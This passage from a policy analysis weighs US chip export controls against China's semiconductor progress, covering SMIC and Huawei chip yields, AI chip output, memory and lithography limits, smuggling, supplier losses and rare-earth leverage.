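| Poor yield and extra steps | $13,000 | 30% | 24 | $542 |

The wafer in the last row costs 30 per cent more than the one in the first, but each working chip costs about three and a half times as much.

Defects reduce the share of working chips most when the chips are large. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without one is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. If 30 per cent of chips measuring 665 square millimetres work, D is about 0.18, and with the same process 48 per cent of chips measuring 400 square millimetres would work, as would 82 per cent of those measuring 107.

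These areas come from real Huawei chips, but the yields are only illustrative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that the two processor dies (pieces of silicon) in Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 are about 665 square millimetres each. It estimates that those in the 2026 chip are about 400 each, and thinks Huawei made them smaller to improve the yield. Huawei's 2023 phone chip measured 107 square millimetres, so a process that is barely usable for AI chips can be good enough for phones.

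### From the Mate 60 Pro to the Kirin 9030

That phone chip was the Kirin 9000s, in the Mate 60 Pro that Huawei released in August 2023. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made it on a 7 nm process called N+2. The chip was only 2 per cent larger than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5 nm process. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process.

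The phone confirmed that China could make advanced chips without EUV machines, but not the rest of Kotasthane's forecast, because taking a chip apart doesn't show how many others SMIC had to discard.

SMIC's best process in production is now N+3, which it uses for the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner took one of these chips apart and measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that does use EUV but is several generations old, has slightly fewer, at 107.7 million. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that N+3 still falls well short of commercial 5 nm processes.

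Ahmad and Wagner found that the best version of the Kirin 9030 performs like an Android flagship from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer calculation than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Huawei's designs and SMIC's process both contribute to this difference. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's first 5 nm process, but would take longer and cost more to develop than N+3 did.

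The available yield estimates come from outsiders and concern large AI chips on older processes, so yields on N+3 may be better or worse. The Japanese brokerage Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30 per cent for Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Bloomberg reported roughly 20 per cent for the largest chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. These figures fit Kotasthane's forecast, but the Mizuho estimate is less reliable than it looks because many of the 910C's processor dies reportedly came from TSMC.

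Analysts also disagree about how many advanced wafers China makes. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that put output below 20,000 wafers, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC alone would make 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, which it calls a conservative estimate. If Nikkei's figures are also monthly, SemiAnalysis' 2025 estimate is more than double Nikkei's output figure.

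### AI chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei's Ascend chips are the nearest Chinese equivalent to Nvidia's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated both companies' output and converted the 2026 figures into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
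| Computing power of 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but its chips provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power in total. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is only 6 per cent. These figures are based on chip specifications, and Huawei probably does worse in practice because its software is less mature.

Kotasthane's forecast concerned lithography and yield, but Epoch AI finds that the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory. It expects about 430,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends to use Korean memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and assumes this stockpile will run out during the year. Another 750,000 are a model that probably uses a slower kind of memory instead, which the Chinese company CXMT can already make in volume. Liang and Li, who look at Chinese designers as a group, put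 more weight on SMIC's limited capacity.

China's memory production is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China can make for Huawei in 2026, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. But by then it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does. Together, these estimates imply that with only Chinese memory, Huawei would still produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

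Huawei has since moved up the expected launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to another Global Times report, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). The earlier date doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make, though. CXMT has also started mass production of a new generation of memory chips.

Evidence about cost is more limited. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best 2026 model, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar and the same memory speed per dollar. This roughly supports Kotasthane's expectation of higher costs, but the Huawei price is an assumption, and even the actual price may be below the production cost if the chip is subsidized or sold at a loss.

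### Chinese-made lithography machines

China needs its own lithography machines to make chips without ASML. It has begun producing immersion machines, and *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes a move towards limited commercial use. These machines would at least let SMIC keep using its present method if ASML could no longer supply or service its older machines.

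Huawei is paying for much of the effort. It funds Chinese lithography suppliers and presses SMIC to use their machines, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The most prominent of these machines contains lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML. A machine assembled in China can therefore still depend on a single European supplier, and China will need to make lenses of that quality to end this dependence.

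EUV is much further off. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing it. The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype of an EUV light source, one part of the machine. The company claimed that 90 per cent of the prototype was Chinese-made. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) put the light source three to five years from mass production.

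The prototype produces 15 watts, whereas ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. A weak source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a fab would get too few wafers from a very expensive machine. A complete machine also needs mirrors, masks and a stage that positions the wafer precisely.

Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University said China had announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He suspected that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Epoch AI also expects no Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, which would leave SMIC unable to print transistors more densely than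 a 5 nm process allows for the rest of the decade.

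## Whether export controls can work

Kotasthane expected the US controls to "hobble" China's chip sector, but he called thinking they would destroy it "hubris". He thought China could develop credible alternatives in about a decade. Some of the strongest supporters of the controls also think China will eventually develop them. They disagree with him about how much a delay is worth and what the United States gives up to get it.

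### Siliconcraft

Kotasthane and Manchi's scheme of siliconcraft starts from a government's goals, which may be to deny a technology to a rival, outpace the rival, make the supply chain more resilient, or influence how the rival's citizens think and act. On The Seen and the Unseen, Kotasthane listed instruments for the first three goals but none for the fourth.

| Goal | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Deny | Sanctions and export controls, limits on the movement of engineers, bans on military use, screening of investment |
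| Outpace | Partnerships, subsidies for domestic industry, recruiting a rival's engineers, industrial espionage, economic coercion, keeping the rival dependent on one's own products |
| Make supply resilient | Open-source hardware, mapping the supply chain, partnerships |

Most of the side effects he described come from denial. Keeping engineers apart slows research everywhere. A rule that makes TSMC turn away Chinese customers works as long as TSMC can afford to lose them, but Kotasthane thought the company might look for a backroom deal if the industry slumped. The other goals have drawbacks too. Manchi expected chips to become more expensive if China and the rest of the world each built a complete supply chain, and open-source hardware helps a rival as much as anyone else.

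Kotasthane called the scheme descriptive, but he clearly has preferences. He said partnerships appeal to him "a lot" and that he wanted to show governments they had options other than making everything at home. Asked for their best case in ten years, both authors described something close to pre-pandemic trade. Kumar quotes the book's conclusion that "semiconductor interdependence is a boon not a bane". In Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), Kotasthane also recalled the book's argument that keeping an adversary dependent on your products is an underrated strategy.

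### Showing China what to build

A government that withholds a technology also shows its rival which technology matters. In the 2026 paper, Kotasthane drew this as a loop. When Chinese developers can't get American chips, China works harder on substitutes, and as the substitutes improve, they attract still more effort. Once started, the loop continues without further action from Washington. Selling chips to China starts a different loop, in which the revenue funds American research and keeps American chips ahead.

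Some evidence supports the first loop. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), Beijing used to spend mainly on manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain available, but it now also spends heavily on chip research. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, cite a study that found that Chinese companies under US controls became more innovative if they had relied on American imports, while their American suppliers became less innovative.

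In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, the economist Macchiavelli argues that the controls reduce American leverage and push China towards independence. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply in the same debate that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the current controls, citing the "Made in China 2025" programme. They think the useful question is whether China would have advanced faster without the controls.

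Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and now heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* (September 2025), he challenged anyone to name a sector in which keeping China "addicted" to foreign technology had worked. He said China typically buys a product until it can make its own, then pushes out the foreign supplier.

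In the Takshashila Institution's *Implications of H20 Sale Resumption to China* (2025), Kotasthane pointed out that China has not managed to replace Intel's x86, because so many programs and developers depend on it. He expected CUDA, the software platform for programming Nvidia's chips, to keep customers in the same way. But Google trains its AI models on its own chips and Anthropic uses Amazon's, so it is possible to leave CUDA. Chhabra's colleagues reason that if a well-funded company can do this, a determined state probably could too.

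Chhabra also concedes a point to Manchi and Kotasthane, saying the "shot was fired" with the measures against ZTE and Huawei, after which depending on American technology was a bad bet for Beijing. If so, American policy strengthened China's existing drive for self-reliance, but that doesn't mean Washington can weaken it by selling more chips. If Kotasthane is right that the loop sustains itself, new sales would not stop it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* makes a similar objection to the resumption of H20 sales, arguing that keeping China dependent on American AI technology conflicts with Beijing's plans. Soon after Washington allowed those sales in 2025, Beijing told companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying the chip.

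Manchi and Kotasthane also expected controls to prompt unplanned breakthroughs. Kotasthane's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models competed with American ones despite the restrictions. He concludes that controls have kept China from making leading-edge chips, perhaps gaining the United States two to three years, but have not held back Chinese AI to the same extent. Chinese developers made up for weaker chips with more electricity, better algorithms and a large engineering workforce.

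DeepSeek is weaker evidence than Kotasthane suggests. He says it trained its models on hardware equivalent to the H800, an Nvidia chip built to satisfy the October 2022 limits. Its success shows what good engineers can do with slightly weakened Nvidia chips, but it is little evidence of how they would manage without any. Kotasthane himself thinks some Chinese AI companies are probably short of computing power.

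### Front companies and smuggled servers

Kotasthane thought it very hard to enforce a rule that allows civilian sales but forbids military ones, because chips are hard to track once sold. American officials had reached a similar view, and in October 2022 they restricted sales of advanced chips to China as a whole. His objection is a good one against narrow controls, but supporters of export controls can use it to argue for broad ones.

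Companies can evade broad controls too. According to CSIS, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million dies for its Ascend AI processors. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so these were enough for about a million chips, before any losses in packaging. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. At that rate, a million chips would take Huawei five years to make, though Epoch AI's estimate of its production is much higher.

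In another case, three men allegedly bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips through a company called Luxuriate Your Life. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore charged the men with deceiving the manufacturers, Dell and Supermicro. Girishankar and Borman reply that Chinese developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips and wait for them to pass through other countries. Even when the controls don't stop smuggling, they make the chips slower and more expensive to get.

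Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips. Factories make millions of chips, which are small enough to hide, whereas the machines are heavy, sell in small numbers and need specialists to install and maintain them. The best answer to Kotasthane's point about enforcement is to focus controls on the machines, and by 2026 he had moved toward that position.

### Who pays for lost sales

Kotasthane and Manchi expected controls to become harder to sustain as companies lost money. Crosignani, Han and colleagues measured the losses in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and other institutions on three US control lists, then used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with unaffected American companies of similar size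 in the same industry.

The suppliers cut ties with the listed customers, as Washington intended, but also with other Chinese customers, probably because they feared these would pass goods on to the listed ones. Over the next three years they found no new customers at home or in friendly countries to replace those they had lost. When the government announced a listing, their share prices fell 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell.

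Capital spending did not fall significantly, so the study only partly supports the idea that controls leave American companies with less to invest. The effect on research budgets may have been different. Most of the study period also came before the October 2022 rules, and not all the suppliers it covers are chip companies. Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the study, treats the losses as a serious argument against controls. Girishankar and Borman accept the losses but think American companies would be worse off if China reached the frontier sooner and competed with them worldwide.

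That reply depends on other countries not supplying China with what the US withholds. Bonnet and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024. They followed 32 categories of goods from the chip supply chain and four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023. For each exporting country, they compared the change in sales of restricted goods to China with the change in sales that the controls did not target.

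| Estimated effect on exports to China | Change |
|---|---|
| US chips | −21% |
| US chipmaking equipment | No statistically significant change |
| Chipmaking equipment from other countries, average | +66% |
| Chipmaking equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Chipmaking equipment from Japan | +65% |

The increase in equipment from other countries appeared after about eight months, persisted, and was worth about $11.45 billion a year. Taiwan was the exception, with lower exports of both chips and equipment. The estimates don't show that China bought the machines it most wanted, because broad trade categories mix advanced tools with tools for older chips, which the controls didn't restrict. Still, allied toolmakers sold more to China while Washington was asking their governments to restrict those sales. Lost sales made cooperation more expensive, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still introduced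 controls.

### What a few years are worth

Huawei provides the strongest evidence that denial works, because its record comes close to showing what a Chinese company could do with and without the controls. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* (autumn 2025), Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, said Huawei had designed the most powerful AI chip in the world in 2019, at least on paper. After losing access to TSMC, which had made that chip, Huawei produced no AI chips until 2024, by McGuire's account, and in 2025 Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's.

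McGuire expected the gap to grow. He compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that Nvidia's chip for late 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's chip for that year. If Nvidia made 7 to 8 million of them, Huawei would need to make about 200 million of its own to match their total computing power. This assumes that both companies make only their best chips, which McGuire admits is unrealistic, but a more careful calculation would still leave a large gap.

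McGuire's production figures already look too low. He cited a report that Huawei would make 600,000 AI chips in 2026, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. But Epoch AI credits Huawei with only a small fraction of Nvidia's total computing power, so his broader conclusion holds.

McGuire and Chhabra are defending a policy they helped make, and Chhabra's employer competes with Chinese AI companies. Even so, Chhabra identifies the dispute's central assumption, which concerns how soon AI will have transformative effects. He sees "next to no likelihood" of stopping China's drive for self-sufficiency, and asks what happens in the meantime. In September 2025 he expected AI to gain transformative capabilities within about three years. If he is right, a delay of a few years could cover the period that matters most, and Chinese success in the 2030s would come too late to undo the effect. If AI instead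 spreads gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did, the same delay would be worth much less, and the United States would have given up a large market for it.

Kotasthane, who takes the gradual view, responded to the argument over Anthropic's Mythos model in *#157 Tech Geopolitics ICYMI*, a May 2026 issue of Takshashila's Technopolitik newsletter. Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic delayed its public release while American firms patched their software. Supporters of controls argued that with more computing power, China might have trained such a model first. Kotasthane replied that AI does not change national power the way nuclear weapons did, and that the United States also conducts offensive cyber operations. He concluded from Mythos that every country needs better defences, whoever trains the model.

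His advice about defences is sound, but it doesn't settle who should have the model first. Because an American company had built the model, American companies could patch their software before the release, and even a lead of a few months was useful. Mythos also appeared within about a year of Chhabra's forecast, which makes rapid progress harder to dismiss.

### China's turn to deny

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics, and China processes most of the world's supply. In 2010 it restricted rare earth exports to Japan during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands. Kotasthane thought a repeat would be predictable, and therefore less effective.

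China tried again on a larger scale in April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and related magnets. US imports of Chinese rare earths fell by 96 per cent within a month, and some prices more than doubled, according to CEIBS's *China’s real rare earth trump card*. American carmakers warned that they would soon have to stop production. China partly relaxed the rules, which reportedly helped bring about the tariff truce that the two countries agreed in Geneva in May.

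Washington then relaxed some of its chip controls. S&P Global reports that the Commerce Department lifted its licence requirement for sales of EDA software to China on July 2. Later that month the department promised to license the H20. Girishankar and Borman describe the chip reversal as a response to China's easing of its rare-earth restrictions. In October China announced wider rules that would require foreign companies to get a licence to export products containing more than 0.1 per cent of certain rare earths. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Export Controls* reports that these rules also singled out buyers involved in making advanced chips. The following month Washington suspended its affiliates rule as part of a trade deal.

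The restrictions were predictable because China had been adding controls on gallium, germanium and other materials since 2023. But Washington had not prepared for them, and they worked within weeks. McGuire thinks the United States could have responded by cutting off the Taiwanese chips that the Chinese carmaker BYD needs for its driver-assistance systems. Even if he is right, Washington still chose to make concessions.

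In October 2025 Kotasthane argued that China's power was overstated. He wrote in Takshashila Institution's *Seven Points Worth Thinking About China’s Gameplay on Rare Earths* (2025) that countries can stockpile rare earths because they need so little of them. The United States imported only $170 million worth in 2024, so even a tenfold price rise would hardly matter. Carmakers can also build motors without rare-earth magnets, though these motors are less efficient or bulkier.

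The low import bill is a poor measure of the risk. During the pandemic, a shortage of cheap chips stopped production of expensive cars, and a shortage of magnets can do the same. Kotasthane's argument is stronger over the longer term. In *The Geopolitics of Critical Minerals*, Kotasthane (2026) notes that Japan has halved its use of rare earths since 2010 and cut its dependence on China from 90 to 60 per cent. Lynas has also begun refining heavy rare earths in Malaysia, reportedly the first commercial production outside China in twenty years. But Japan needed about fifteen years to make even this much progress, while China won its concessions in a few months.

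Kotasthane's argument that China's advantage should fade also supports American controls. He says leverage depends on how easily a buyer can find a substitute, how far one supplier dominates, and how large the technological gap is. In his view, others can copy all of China's refining techniques. No one has yet copied ASML's EUV machine, so by his test a ban on selling it should stay effective much longer.

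### A return to trade without a slump

Kotasthane also predicted that chip sales to China would resume during one of the industry's regular slumps. In late 2023, he thought governments could maintain their restrictions because demand was high. Once demand fell, he expected American suppliers to say they had no other buyers, and Washington would have to either allow the sales or let its companies fail.

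Washington did allow more sales in 2025 and 2026, but the slump had not come. McGuire described demand for Nvidia's chips as "completely through the roof" in the autumn of 2025. Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion on the H20 after the April ban, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for access to the Chinese market, but the company wasn't short of customers. In his own 2026 account, Kotasthane attributes the reversal to Huang's lobbying and the trade negotiations with Beijing.

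He correctly predicted that commercial pressure would weaken the controls, but misjudged the conditions under which it would do so. He also expected Chinese buyers to be waiting for the chips, but by August 2025 Nvidia had asked its suppliers to suspend H20 production after Beijing discouraged purchases. In February 2026 Washington approved a small number of H200 sales, though it was still unclear whether Chinese regulators would let the chips in. McGuire suspects that Beijing was holding out for better chips, since it still seemed to want Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

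### Where Kotasthane would now draw the line

Kotasthane's opposition to chip controls has grown stronger since the book. In July 2025 he still thought it might be justifiable to keep the most advanced chips from China, but saw no strategic sense in restricting more than that. By April 2026 he thought restricting chips made no sense at all, though limits on the best lithography machines might still have some strategic value. He wrote these later pieces without Manchi, so they don't show whether Manchi has changed his mind too.

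He also judges the controls by India's interests rather than Washington's. India can run Chinese open-source AI models on whatever hardware it likes, which makes it less dependent on American companies. The more the United States held back Chinese AI, the fewer suppliers India would have. An American official could accept this reasoning and still want to keep the controls.
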